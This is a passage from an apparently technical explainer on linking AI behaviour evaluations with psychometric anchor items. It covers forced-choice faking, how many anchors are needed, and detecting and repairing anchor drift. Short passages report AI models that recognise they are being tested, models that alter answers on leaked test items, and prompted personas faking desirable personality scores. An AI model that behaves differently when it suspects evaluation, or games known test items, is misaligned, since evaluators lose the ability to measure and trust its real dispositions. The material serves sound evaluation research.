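The way the statements were paired may also help explain the drop in faking. Because of the matching, the two statements in each of the 30 pairs either both point in the desirable direction or both point away from it. Twelve pairs combine a positively worded item with a reversed one, but all twelve involve neuroticism, the one trait on which a low score is desirable. Suppose the instruction to impress moves a persona equally far in the desirable direction on all five traits. If the two statements in a pair have equal discriminations, both utilities change by the same amount and the choice stays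 the same. The matched test therefore hardly responds to a uniform shift, whether it comes from faking or from a real difference.

The format itself thus probably causes some of the reduction, and that part doesn't show that the models answered more candidly. An evaluator would learn little from these pairs about which of two AI models has the better character overall. The pairs are better suited to comparing profiles, such as whether a model is more agreeable than it is conscientious.

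### What counts as the same item?

If a statement had the same utility wherever it appeared, an evaluator could reuse single statements as anchors in new pairs. Bunji and Okada call this constant utility an important assumption of the Thurstonian model. In their example, "active" appears in one block with "depressed", "rational" and "honest" and in another with "careful", "patient" and "emotional", and it should have the same utility in both.

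In *Influence of Context on Item Parameters in Forced-Choice Personality Assessments*, Lin and Brown (2016) tested whether a statement behaves the same when the block around it changes. They compared a questionnaire made of three-statement blocks with a version that had one more statement in each block. The estimates for the shared statements were highly similar, with a few exceptions. This suggests that adding a statement to a block is fairly safe, but every statement kept its original companions, so the result is weaker evidence about moving a statement to an entirely new block. In *From Likert to Forced Choice*, Fu, Kyllonen and Tan (2024) separate two assumptions that test developers often make together: that a statement behaves the same in a rating scale as in a pair, and that it behaves the same in two different pairs.

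A few exceptions can matter a great deal for an anchor, because a link may depend on only a handful of items. It is safer to keep the whole choice set unchanged and treat it as one item. The response model that Okada and colleagues used already requires this in part. It gives each statement its own discrimination but estimates thresholds for each pair, so the thresholds are unknown when a statement is paired with a new partner.

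Adding an option to an ordinary choice item can also change the item. Suppose a model answers a borderline request half the time and declines half the time, and an evaluator adds a third option, answering with a one-line note. The standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model to several options follows Luce's choice axiom, under which an added option never changes the relative odds of the others. If all three options are equally attractive, each gets a third, so refusals fall from 50% to 33%. But the note hardly changes the answer, so the model may divide its answers between the two versions and still decline half the time. Fang and colleagues mention the standard example of this problem, in which a commuter chooses between a red bus and an identical blue one. The evaluator can't work out the location of the three-option item from the two-option version, so she has to calibrate it again.

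The order of the options matters too. Autenrieth presented every pair in both orders, five times each, and averaged the choices. He relied on Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that order effects in language models mostly signal indifference. Averaging the choice rates gives the correct 50% if a model is indifferent, but it makes a real preference look weaker. For example, a model with a preference of 1 logit and a bias of 2 logits towards whichever option comes first chooses its preferred option 95% of the time when that option comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average is 61%, which corresponds to 0.45 logits. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers the full 1 logit.

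Two teams can treat both orders as one anchor or as two separate anchors, but they must make the same choice. They also need the same wording for every option, the same answer format and the same scoring rule. If an option has to change, perhaps because it mentions a product that no longer exists, the new version is a new item. The reference panel can answer both versions, and the old one can remain the anchor for models that have already answered it.

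Keeping choice sets whole leaves fewer possible anchors. The 60 statements that Okada and colleagues selected could provide up to 60 anchors when rated singly, but at most 30 as pairs.

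## How many anchor items are enough, and which ones?

Keeping choice sets whole can leave an evaluator with few anchors. How many she needs depends on two errors in the measured gap between models, sampling noise and item-specific differences that come from the models' quirks. More trials reduce the sampling noise, but only more anchors can average out the item-specific differences.

### How the linking error shrinks

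Take the simplest case, in which the Rasch formula holds apart from these errors and the two scales differ only by a shift. On anchor j, the gap between models A and B in log-odds is

L_Bj − L_Aj = (θ_B − θ_A) + d_j + e_j

where d_j is the item-specific difference between the two models and e_j is sampling noise. Suppose the d_j average zero over all the items that could have served as anchors, have a standard deviation of σ, and are independent of each other. The evaluator averages the gaps over m anchors. The variance of an average of m independent quantities is their variance divided by m, so

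Var(average gap) = σ²/m + v/m

where v is the variance of the noise on one anchor. With n trials per model and rates near one half, v is about 8/n. As n grows, the second term disappears and only the linking error remains:

linking error = σ/√m

The table gives the total standard error of the gap when σ is 0.5 logits.

| Anchors | 25 trials each | 100 trials each | 1,000 trials each | Unlimited trials |
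|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Suppose B is really 0.3 logits more deferential than A. With five anchors and unlimited trials, that gap is only 1.3 standard errors, so the evaluator can't confidently say which model is more deferential. With 20 anchors the gap is 2.7 standard errors, and with 40 it is 3.8. With 12 it is about two, but the estimate would miss the usual significance threshold about half the time. The evaluator would need about 22 anchors to pass the threshold four times in five.

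An evaluator who can run 500 trials per model should spread them over many anchors. Five anchors with 100 trials each give an error of 0.26, while 20 anchors with 25 trials each give 0.17. The noise term is the same because it depends only on the total number of trials. With few trials per item, some rates will be 0% or 100%, which have no finite log-odds, so the evaluator should estimate each model's θ from all its anchor answers together instead of averaging log-odds.

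She can estimate σ from her own data. Suppose the gaps on ten anchors have a standard deviation of 0.6, and each rate comes from 100 trials. The variance of the gaps is 0.36, of which noise accounts for about 0.08, so σ is about 0.53. The total error is 0.6/√10, or 0.19. With only five anchors, the estimate of σ is uncertain by about a third, and a 95% interval must extend 2.8 standard errors either way instead of the usual two.

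A σ of 0.5 may be too low for AI models. Even the smallest misfit Wang and colleagues found in their panel is roughly half a logit per model near the middle of the scale. If two models' misfits are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.7, and the evaluator would need about 43 anchors instead of 22 to detect a gap of 0.3 as reliably. But Wang and colleagues found their items with searches aimed at one model at a time, so ordinary items may fit better.

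The formula also assumes that each anchor adds independent evidence. This assumption fails if 20 anchors consist of four versions of each of five scenarios, because a model that responds unusually to one version will probably respond unusually to the others. If the item-specific differences correlate at 0.5 within each scenario, the 20 anchors are only as informative as eight independent ones, and the linking error is 0.18 instead of 0.11.

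At the other extreme, Fischer, Rohm and colleagues (2021) point out in *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* that a single anchor would be enough if it fully reflected the trait and worked the same way in both groups. In that case, σ is zero.

### The rule of 20 items or 20%

The usual advice is for test forms to share 20 items or 20% of the test, whichever is larger. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026) attributes this rule to William Coffman's 1971 technical report on the SAT and the College Board's other admissions tests. Under this rule, forms of 40 or 100 items need 20 anchors, and forms of 200 items need 40. A textbook by Kolen and Brennan recommends about 20% for large item pools but, as Fischer and colleagues note, gives no figure for pools of fewer than 200 items.

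Linking error depends on the number of anchors, not their share of the form. Twenty per cent of a 25-item form is five anchors, and 20% of a 200-item form is 40, so with the same σ the short form's linking error is nearly three times as large. The minimum of 20 items therefore limits this error better than the percentage does, but on a 30-item form it leaves only ten items that aren't shared. Weber and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of separate forms, which is to stop test-takers from preparing for known questions.

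Early studies found that fewer anchors could work. Weber and colleagues describe a 1988 study by Hills and others in which 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 anchors worked well alongside 45 unshared items, but five did not. Yang and Houang found in 1996 that 12, 20 and 30 anchors gave similar results on 60-item tests. Hanson and Béguin, however, found less error with 20 anchors than with 10.

David Vale, who described the double-anchor design, found in a 1986 simulation that far fewer common items, just two, were enough to link the scales of groups that differed in ability. But the simulated people answered as the response model predicts, and the common items had the same true properties in both groups. Under those conditions σ is zero, and two precisely estimated items can determine *A* and *B*, the only unknowns in a straight-line conversion. With a σ of 0.5, two anchors would leave a linking error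 of 0.35 logits even if every model answered them an unlimited number of times.

### Testing the rule

Fischer and colleagues tested how few anchors a short test can have when the Rasch formula is slightly wrong. They simulated 500 or 3,000 students taking four 25-item reading tests between grades 5 and 12. The students improved by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 logits from one test to the next. Neighbouring tests shared three, five, seven or nine items (12%, 20%, 28% or 36% of each test).

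When all items had the same discrimination, estimates of the students' average level showed no notable bias, even with three anchors. When the discriminations varied around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.14, the estimates tended to be too low, except with nine anchors. The bias never reached 10% of the true value, but with three anchors it accumulated from one test to the next. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the share of anchors should exceed 20% when the Rasch formula fits imperfectly, and suggest seven anchors for a 25-item form.

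Their misfit was mild compared with the roughly tenfold differences in discrimination that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found between safety items, so seven anchors would probably be too few for a Rasch link between forms made of such items. Fischer and colleagues recommend fitting the 2PL as a diagnostic to find anchors with unusually high or low discriminations.

They also tried four linking methods. Fixed anchors and two versions of mean/mean linking gave nearly identical results, but concurrent calibration converged in only 51% of runs. The researchers used a different numerical method for concurrent calibration to save computing time, which may partly explain the low rate. An evaluator who fits all the answers together with only a handful of anchors should still check that the program has converged.

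Weber and colleagues' simulation covers more conditions. They linked three forms in a chain and varied four things:

- the length of each form (20, 40, 60 or 80 items)
- the share of anchors (5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25%)
- the number of people per form (25, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000)
- the chance of guessing correctly (none, or one in eight, six or four)

Those choices make 400 scenarios. The study ran each one 1,000 times with new items and people, then compared the linked estimates with the true values.

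Doubling the share of anchors raised the correlation between true and estimated ability by 0.01, while doubling the length of the form raised it by 0.07. Weber and colleagues fitted the benefit of anchors on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5% to 10% should help as much as going from 10% to 20%. Doubling the share of anchors lowered the correlation for item locations by 0.02, but also reduced the errors in the estimates. The researchers suggest that the true locations vary less in larger anchor sets, which lowers the correlation without making the estimates worse.

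A link can be bad even when the correlation is high, because shifting every estimate by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged. In this simulation, doubling the share of anchors reduced the typical error in ability by 10.4 units, which is strange on a scale where people's abilities have a standard deviation of about 1. The average error was about 8 units, so a minority of very bad links must dominate the averages. In the smallest scenarios, 5% of a 20-item form is one anchor, and mean/sigma cannot set the unit from one anchor because a single item has no spread. The size of the reduction is therefore a poor guide to how much extra anchors would improve a link that already works.

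Sample size mattered more for the item estimates. With 25 or 50 people, many runs failed to converge, and Weber and colleagues judge the estimates unacceptable. Increasing the sample from 100 to 500 people raised the correlation for discriminations from 0.47 to 0.73. A panel of 40 AI models that answer each item once would be in the range they reject.

### A thousand real exams

*The biggest equating study in the world ever*, a Cambridge Assessment report, used answers from 1,000 real exams, each taken by at least 5,000 candidates, because simulated people follow the formula that generated them. The study split each exam into two forms, with shared items making up 18%, 25%, 33% or 40% of each form. It then used the answers of two groups of 50 to 2,000 candidates, one group for each form. On average, the groups differed by zero, 0.4 or 0.8 standard deviations. Combining the four anchor lengths,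 five sample sizes and three group differences gave 60 scenarios.

In each scenario, the researchers applied 69 techniques and compared the results with a conversion based on every candidate's answers to both forms. They measured the average error as a percentage of the maximum mark.

The value of extra anchors depended heavily on the method. Frequency estimation, a classical method, matches the two groups on their anchor scores and treats marks with the same percentile rank as equivalent. With 2,000 candidates per form and the largest group difference, its median error was 6.5% when the forms shared 18% of their items and 3.3% when they shared 40%. With 50 candidates, the error fell only from 8.1% to 6.8%. With 2,000 candidates and equivalent groups, sharing 40% of items instead of 18% changed the error by only 0.09 percentage points, because there was no group difference to correct.

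Frequency estimation needs long anchors because scores on a few items are unreliable. Two candidates with the same short anchor score can still differ in ability, so matching the groups on that score removes only part of the difference between them. Methods that allow for this unreliability had less bias. A partial credit model, which extends the Rasch formula to questions worth several marks, was much less sensitive to anchor length, and differences between conditions were often one percentage point or less.

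At 25% overlap and the largest group difference, the best method with 50 candidates was the partial credit model, which had an average error of 2.9%. With 2,000 candidates, the best was a version of that model that also estimates discriminations, which had an average error of 1.4%. By this measure, a good response model with 18% or 25% overlap is often adequate.

That result doesn't transfer directly to AI models. Everyone in an exam sat the same paper under the same conditions, so there was little to make the anchors change between groups. Individual quirks also average out over hundreds of candidates, but they don't in a comparison of two AI models. So σ was probably small in those exams. An evaluator of AI models should calculate the number of anchors from her own σ and the smallest gap she wants to detect.

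### Covering the content

More anchors help only if they represent what the forms measure. Suppose half the items on each form are about the user's factual errors and half are about the user's bad plans. Model B is 0.2 logits more deferential than model A on facts and 1.0 logits more deferential on plans, so the average gap over the form is 0.6. If all the anchors are about facts, the estimated gap will be 0.2, and adding more factual anchors will make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

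Education researchers disagree about how closely anchors must match the test. Some want the anchors to be a miniature version of the test, with the same mix of content and the same difficulty, while others require only the same content. Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker (2015), in *Evaluating Common Item Block Options when Faced with Practical Constraints*, argue that the content may not need to match if the whole test measures one ability.

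Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker used four professional licensing and certification exams of 35 to 100 items, each divided into 4 to 11 content areas. They randomly split each exam's candidates into two groups and treated their one form as two, so any change in a score after conversion was an error. The anchors made up 15% or 25% of the items. Some sets matched the content of the exam, others came close, and others came almost entirely from one area. A further set contained half the items. They conclude that a strict content match may be unnecessary for a one-dimensional exam, and that using all the common items may be better than using a smaller, carefully balanced set.

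But their design makes the problem too easy. Two random halves of the same candidates should be about equally good in every content area, so even a one-sided set of anchors will correctly show almost no difference between them. Developers train AI models differently, so a model may be unusually deferential about plans but not about facts. A single dimension also explained less than half the variance across the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied. Matching the content seems much more important for AI models than it was in these exams.

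An evaluator can still use every common item if she weights the content areas properly. Suppose she has 15 factual anchors and five about plans. She can average the gaps within each area and then give each average half the weight, which removes the bias towards facts. With a σ of 0.5 within each area, the linking error is 0.13 logits, only slightly more than the 0.11 for ten anchors of each kind.

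### Covering the range

Anchors also need suitable locations. Fischer and colleagues note that the further apart the groups are, the wider the stretch of the scale that the anchors must cover. Spread matters most when the evaluator has to estimate the unit *A* as well as the shift *B*. If she fits a straight line through the anchors, the linking error at a point θ is roughly

σ√(1/m + (θ − c)²/(ms²))

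where c is the anchors' average location and s is the standard deviation of their locations. With 20 anchors and a σ of 0.5, the error for a model two units from the centre is 0.25 if s is 1, but 0.46 if s is 0.5. Packing the anchors into the middle nearly doubles it.

Weber and colleagues cite earlier work in which anchors of middling difficulty gave better estimates. This makes sense because answers to an item that is much too easy or too hard for most test-takers are nearly certain in advance. A model four logits from an item's location gives about a fourteenth as much information per trial as a model at that location. Middling anchors are a good choice when the models are close together and the scales share a unit. For a panel that runs from very stubborn to very deferential models, the evaluator should place anchors throughout the range so each model has several nearby.

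An item that every model answers the same way is the extreme case. Suppose every model confirms the user's mistake in every trial. Under the Rasch formula, the probability of those answers gets closer to 1 as the item's location moves down the scale, wherever the models are. The calibration program therefore can't find a finite best estimate of the item's location. In the limit, the probability is 1 for every arrangement of the models, so the item provides no evidence about whether A or B is higher.

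More trials don't help much, because a model with log-odds of 6 and one with log-odds of 9 will usually both confirm 100 times out of 100. An item that every model confirms 70% of the time is also useless, however much the models differ on other items, because its discrimination is about zero.

### Choosing sharp anchors

Under the 2PL, the evaluator divides a gap in log-odds by the item's discrimination to get a gap in θ. A quirk of 0.5 logits therefore distorts θ by 0.25 on an anchor with a discrimination of 2, but by 1 on an anchor with a discrimination of 0.5. If quirks are about the same size in logits on all items, anchors with higher discrimination reduce the linking error as well as the sampling noise.

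Weber and colleagues found that when the anchors' average discrimination rose by 0.1, the correlation between true and estimated ability rose by 0.05, five times the gain from doubling the share of anchors. The correlation between true and estimated item locations rose by 0.10.

But sharp items work well only near their own locations. Three units from its location, an item with a discrimination of 2 gives about a quarter as much information per trial as one with a discrimination of 0.5. The evaluator should therefore look for the sharpest items within each part of the range and each content area. If she takes the sharpest items overall, she may end up with several versions of one scenario.

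In a small panel, some items also look sharp by chance. She can avoid most of this bias by calibrating the candidates on half of the panel, choosing anchors from those results and re-estimating those anchors on the other half, although each estimate then rests on fewer models. She should also start with more anchors than the calculation requires, since she may have to drop some after statistical checks for drift.

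## What happens when an anchor item works differently for different models?

Anchor drift is a change in an anchor item's location or discrimination between the models, versions or occasions that the anchor should link. The item-specific differences that cause linking error vary in direction, so they average out over many anchors. But drift can shift a whole group of anchors in the same direction, and adding more anchors of the same kind doesn't reduce the resulting error.

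Psychometricians call this problem differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if members of two groups respond to it differently despite having the same disposition level. Anchor drift is DIF in an anchor item, where the groups are the two panels or the two occasions.

The condition about equal levels is essential. If panel Y confirms the Sydney claim in 80% of trials and panel X in 50%, panel Y may just be more deferential, and the item may work the same way for both. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares models' answers to the same questionnaire items in Chinese and English, but it doesn't treat the differences as ordinary DIF, because it doesn't adjust for an underlying trait.

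### Why anchors drift

Developers may train a model on the anchors, often without knowing it. A model that has seen the Sydney item and a discussion of the right answer in its training data may correct that claim but still confirm similar ones. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall items accurately, understood the scoring, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. The study shows that published items are risky anchors, but it does not establish how much this knowledge changes a model's score in an ordinary test.

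Training can also tie a model's response to particular wording. Suppose a developer trains a model to be less deferential, using thousands of examples in which the user begins "I'm pretty sure that". The new model may learn to correct whatever follows that phrase but remain deferential otherwise. Anchors that contain the phrase will then drift, while the others won't. There is less evidence for this cause than for the others.

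A model may also react to signs that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found at least three kinds of this awareness in open models, and they were only weakly related. Of 15 correlations between its experiments, only one was significant. An evaluator therefore can't measure test recognition once per model and subtract it from every anchor. Anchors that look like benchmark questions may drift while anchors taken from ordinary conversations don't.

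Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored, every hour for more than four months, 189 endpoints, the addresses through which ten providers offer their models. By tracking the probabilities of single tokens, it found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and which users might expect to be stable.

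Model updates can affect behaviour. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If a provider updates a model between the anchor items and the rest of the form, the two sets of answers come from different models.

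*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this kind of drift from substitution, in which a provider swaps one model for another. Methods for detecting substitution often pool answers to average out variation within a model, so they can miss a change that happens under the same model label.

The test itself may also differ between groups. Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, compared 424 twelve-year-olds who took 15 items of an intelligence test on a computer with 572 who took them on paper. The items looked identical, but their relative difficulties differed between the two versions. The difference was significant at the 5% level for about 22% of item pairs.

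In AI tests, the grader is often another model. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to regrade answers that GPT-5.2 had already graded. One Grok configuration's rate of unsafe answers rose from 28.8% to 32.7%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. In logits, the shifts are about 0.18 and 0.42, so changing the grader shifted GPT-4o-mini's result more than twice as far as Grok's, although Grok's rate rose by more percentage points.

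### How far drift moves the link

If two scales have the same unit, the link is a simple shift:

*B* = mean(b_X) − mean(b_Y)

When k of the n anchors move up by d on scale Y, their average rises by kd/n, so

*B*′ = mean(b_X) − (mean(b_Y) + kd/n) = *B* − kd/n

Every model converted from Y is then placed kd/n too low. If five of 20 anchors drift by 0.8 logits, the error is 0.2 logits, and it is also 0.2 if ten of 40 do.

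When the evaluator must also estimate the unit, the error in the conversion depends on which anchor drifts. In the earlier four-anchor example, the correct conversion was *A* = 1.25 and *B* = 0.5. In a variant of that example, the last anchor's location on Y is 1.8 instead of 0.8 because the models in panel Y confirm this item less often than their other answers predict, perhaps because they saw it in training.

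| | Location on X | Location on Y | Y location after conversion | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.78 | +0.22 |
| Anchor 2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Anchor 3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.21 | −0.29 |
| Anchor 4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.69 | +0.19 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.90 | |

Mean/sigma now gives *A* ≈ 0.82 and *B* ≈ 0.21. Team Y's model at 0.6 converts to about 0.70 instead of 1.25, so one anchor reverses the ranking and makes Team X's model, at 0.9, look more deferential. The error is largest for models at the deferential end. A model at 2 on Y converts to 1.85 instead of 3.0, while one at −1 ends up only 0.14 too high.

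The errors in the table also point to the wrong anchor. Anchor 3 hasn't moved, but it has the largest error because the line has tilted to fit anchor 4. If the evaluator drops anchor 3 and refits, anchor 2 has the largest error. If she drops that too, she has removed two good anchors and kept the bad one, anchor 4. Only anchors 1 and 4 remain, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the errors fall to zero. The model at 0.6 then lands at 0.50.

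She can use the discriminations to find the problem anchor. If they are still 1 on X and 1.25 on Y, the mean/mean method keeps *A* at 1.25 and gives *B* = 0.19. The errors are then −0.31 for each of the first three anchors and +0.94 for the fourth, which now stands out. Dropping that anchor restores the correct conversion.

Discriminations can drift too. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted the 2PL to the answers of 102 language models on mathematics problems in 11 languages. They then measured how well the languages agreed on the order of the items, where 1 means identical order. Agreement was 0.53 for locations but only 0.19 for discriminations, so an evaluator who links translated forms should be wary of setting the scale's unit from discriminations alone.

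### When every anchor moves together

Suppose all the anchors move up by the same amount d for panel Y. Under the Rasch formula, the log-odds of a Y model on anchor j are

θ − (b_j + d) = (θ − d) − b_j

The left side describes a shift in the items with the model unchanged, and the right side describes a model that is less deferential by d answering unchanged items. The two sides are equal for every model and every anchor, so more anchors or trials can't show which reading is right. The items that only panel Y answered don't help either, because the analysis can lower all their locations by d to match. The same holds under the 2PL, which multiplies both sides by the same discrimination.

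Bechger and Maris (2014), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, start from the fact that the data determine the distance between two items within a group, but not the location of either item. Comparing that distance across groups shows whether the two items have moved relative to each other, but not which of them moved.

In the four-anchor example, once the units match, the distances between anchors 1, 2 and 3 are the same on both scales. Anchor 4 is 1.25 logits further from each of them on team Y's scale. Either anchor 4 has moved up by 1.25, or the other three have moved down by 1.25 and anchor 4 has not moved. Team Y's model is at 1.25 under the first reading and at 0 under the second. Both readings fit the data equally well.

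Most evaluators would assume that one anchor moved rather than three. That could be wrong if, for example, the first three anchors require a one-word answer and panel Y's models tend to say "yes" when limited to one word.

Bechger and colleagues give an invented school example with the same structure. Pupils in the last year of primary school and the first year of secondary school answer three arithmetic questions. The difference in difficulty between the second and third questions is the same in both groups, but the first question's difficulty relative to those two is not. One could use the second and third questions as anchors because they are the largest set whose relative difficulties match across the groups, or use the first, a plain subtraction, because both groups should find it easy. Half of the secondary pupils pass the test if the second and third questions are the anchors, compared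 with about 10% if the first is.

An evaluator needs evidence from outside the anchor answers to choose between such readings. If she suspects that the testing conditions caused the difference, she can rerun saved copies of open-weight models alongside the new models, using the new test's prompts, software and grader. The saved models' weights haven't changed, so any systematic change in their answers or grades must come from the conditions. Regrading their stored answers with the new grader shows how much of the change comes from the grader.

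An evaluator can't tell from saved older models whether developers trained newer models on the anchors. For that she needs private items written to the same specification as the published ones. The saved models answer both sets, which puts the private items on the old scale. If a new model then scores 0.8 logits lower on the published items than on the private ones, exposure to the published items is the likely explanation. If it scores equally low on both sets, a real change in disposition is more plausible, provided that the private items haven't leaked.

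A developer could test directly whether training on published anchor items changes a model's responses to them by training two copies of the model, one with the items and one without. An evaluator who suspects that a model recognises the test can compare its responses to the anchors with its responses to similar requests from ordinary use. Tracking token probabilities can show when a model was updated, but not whether the update changed its disposition or only its responses to certain items.

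### Finding and repairing partial drift

When only some anchors drift, their distances from the others change, and statistical checks can detect this. Lord's chi-square compares an anchor's estimates from two calibrations after the evaluator has converted them to one scale. Under the Rasch formula it is

χ² = (b_X − b_Y*)² / (SE_X² + SE_Y²)

where b_Y* is the converted location and the SEs are the standard errors of the two locations on the common scale. Under the 2PL, the statistic combines the differences in location and discrimination, allowing for the correlation between their errors. Without drift, it exceeds 3.84 under the Rasch formula, or 5.99 under the 2PL, only 5% of the time.

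An anchor that differs by 0.5 logits passes the test if both standard errors are 0.2 (χ² is about 3.1) but fails if both are 0.1 (χ² is 12.5). With thousands of trials, almost any anchor will fail, so an evaluator should also set a minimum size for the difference. In one of their checks, Zhang and colleagues flagged an item only if the test was significant and the locations differed by more than 0.5 logits. The test is also circular, because the conversion comes from the same anchors that are being tested. A badly drifted anchor can distort the conversion enough to make the good anchors fail.

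The robust z-score reduces this problem by using the median and the quartiles, which a few extreme values hardly affect. Write D_j for b_X − *A*b_Y, the shift that anchor j implies on its own. Then

z_j = (D_j − median) / (0.74 × IQR)

IQR is the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. The factor 0.74 makes the denominator equal the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. Analysts commonly drop anchors with a z beyond a cut-off between 1.6 and 2 in either direction.

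If nine anchors imply shifts of −0.75, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, the median is 0.50 and the IQR is 0.20. The first anchor then has a z of −8.4, and no other anchor has a z beyond ±1.4. But if the anchors at 0.40 and 0.60 also drop by 1.25, the lower quartile falls to −0.65 and the IQR grows to 1.20. The most extreme z is now −1.5, so all three drifted anchors pass. Calculating z also requires a value of *A*, which may come from drifted anchors.

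In iterative purification, the evaluator links the scales with all the anchors, drops those that fail the check, and repeats this with the rest until none fails. Coniam, Lee and Lampropoulou (2025), in *From Displacement to Stability*, report using this method on an English test with more than 100,000 takers. They fixed the anchors at values set by experts and released any anchor whose freely estimated location differed by more than 0.5 logits. In the reading test, 46 of 76 anchors failed in the first round, two in the second and one in the third, which left 27. In the listening test, 10 of 36 anchors remained.

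Coniam and colleagues regard these losses as quality control. Since the starting values were expert judgements, many of the failures may reflect poor guesses rather than drift. One reading item passed the first round but failed the second, because its displacement doubled from 0.27 to 0.54 logits when the other anchors dropped out. The surviving anchors agree because the procedure removed those that didn't, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that they are stable.

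Robust linking keeps every anchor but limits the influence of the unusual ones. The simplest version uses the median of the implied shifts as *B*. With three of the nine anchors drifted, the median is 0.45, close to its earlier value of 0.50, while the mean has fallen to 0.10. When there are many anchors and none has drifted, the median is less precise than the mean, with a standard error about 25% larger.

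Other versions reduce an anchor's weight as it moves away from the rest. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) lists Halpin's 2024 robust scaling method among procedures that give less weight to items with DIF. All these methods assume that the anchors that agree with one another are the stable ones. If most anchors drift together, the methods will treat them as stable and give less weight to the anchors that didn't drift.

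A Bayesian analysis can instead estimate each anchor's drift, using a prior concentrated near zero. The estimate depends heavily on the prior's width. If an anchor is off by 1 logit with a standard error of 0.2, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an estimated drift of only 0.2 logits, and the other 0.8 counts as evidence about the models. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives an estimated drift of 0.86 logits. A tight prior therefore suits anchors that the evaluator already has reason to trust.

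A horseshoe prior pulls small deviations strongly towards zero but leaves a few large ones almost unchanged. Like the tight prior, it assumes that deviations centre on zero, so if all the anchors shift together, the analysis will attribute the shift to the models.

### Anchors that link ten languages

Zhang and colleagues ran into most of these difficulties in their study of safety across languages. They tested 61 configurations (16 models with up to four randomness settings each) on 315 prompts in ten languages. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, giving 1.9 million responses. Because all the configurations answered the same prompts, the anchors link languages rather than models that answered different forms. The study is therefore evidence about how to choose anchors, but it doesn't test how well anchors place models that answered different items.

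The response model extends the 2PL:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (b_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]))

θ_j is the general safety level of configuration j, and δ_jL is its departure from that level in language L. b_i is the location of prompt i in English. γ_L is how much harder language L makes safe responses in general, and τ_iL is the extra difficulty, or DIF, of prompt i in that language. For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

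The formula has the same limitation as the Rasch link. Adding the same number to γ_L and to every configuration's δ_jL leaves all the probabilities unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the responses alone whether a language is harder or all the models are less safe in it, and any conclusion about this depends on the priors.

Zhang and colleagues first excluded prompts that drew safe responses less than 5% or more than 95% of the time. Iterative purification then left no anchors, because a prompt that was stable in one language was often unstable in another. They instead calculated Lord's chi-square between English and each other language, averaged the results for each prompt, and kept the 40 prompts with the lowest averages as anchors. They used a tight prior to allow these anchors small deviations, and a horseshoe prior for the DIF terms more generally.

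They checked the choice of anchors with logistic regression, which compares configurations with the same total score and needs no common scale. The anchors did better than the other candidates but were clearly not stable. They still had DIF that varied with the safety level in an average of 3.0 of the nine other languages, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates.

For a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues simulated data of the same size, in which they knew which prompts had DIF. They ran 300 simulations for each condition and measured contamination, the share of the 40 chosen anchors that had DIF. In the first two conditions below, the DIF was always 0.46 logits.

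| Prompts with DIF | Equal numbers in each direction | All in one direction | Sizes and directions drawn from the real estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 17.3% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 27.0% |

Choosing anchors at random would give contamination roughly equal to the figure in the first column. The method works very well when DIF goes in both directions, but does worse than chance when half the prompts shift the same way. Contamination of 60.4% would move a mean-based link by about 0.28 logits under the kd/n formula. The last column is weaker evidence because the real estimates came from an analysis that already used the chosen anchors. Zhang and colleagues call that condition a consistency check, not independent validation.

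They also repeated the analysis with each of the other nine languages as the reference. Any two versions shared only about 55 of their 100 largest prompt-specific gaps, though this was far more than expected by chance. The ranking of the configurations was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between versions. English was the least safe language for 19 to 22 of the 61 configurations, whichever reference they used. The choice of reference therefore affects their conclusions about models less than their conclusions about which prompts show DIF.

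Dhar and colleagues faced a similar circularity with ability tests. They used the same data to choose anchors and to test the other items for shifts. The anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. Relative to these anchors, the difficulty of 48.3% of the remaining items in the mathematics benchmark shifted significantly from English, as did 31.8% in Global MMLU, a translated exam in many subjects. The average shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 logits, respectively. Ranks don't change when every item becomes harder by the same amount, so stable ranks can't rule out a uniform shift.

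### Items that favour a model family

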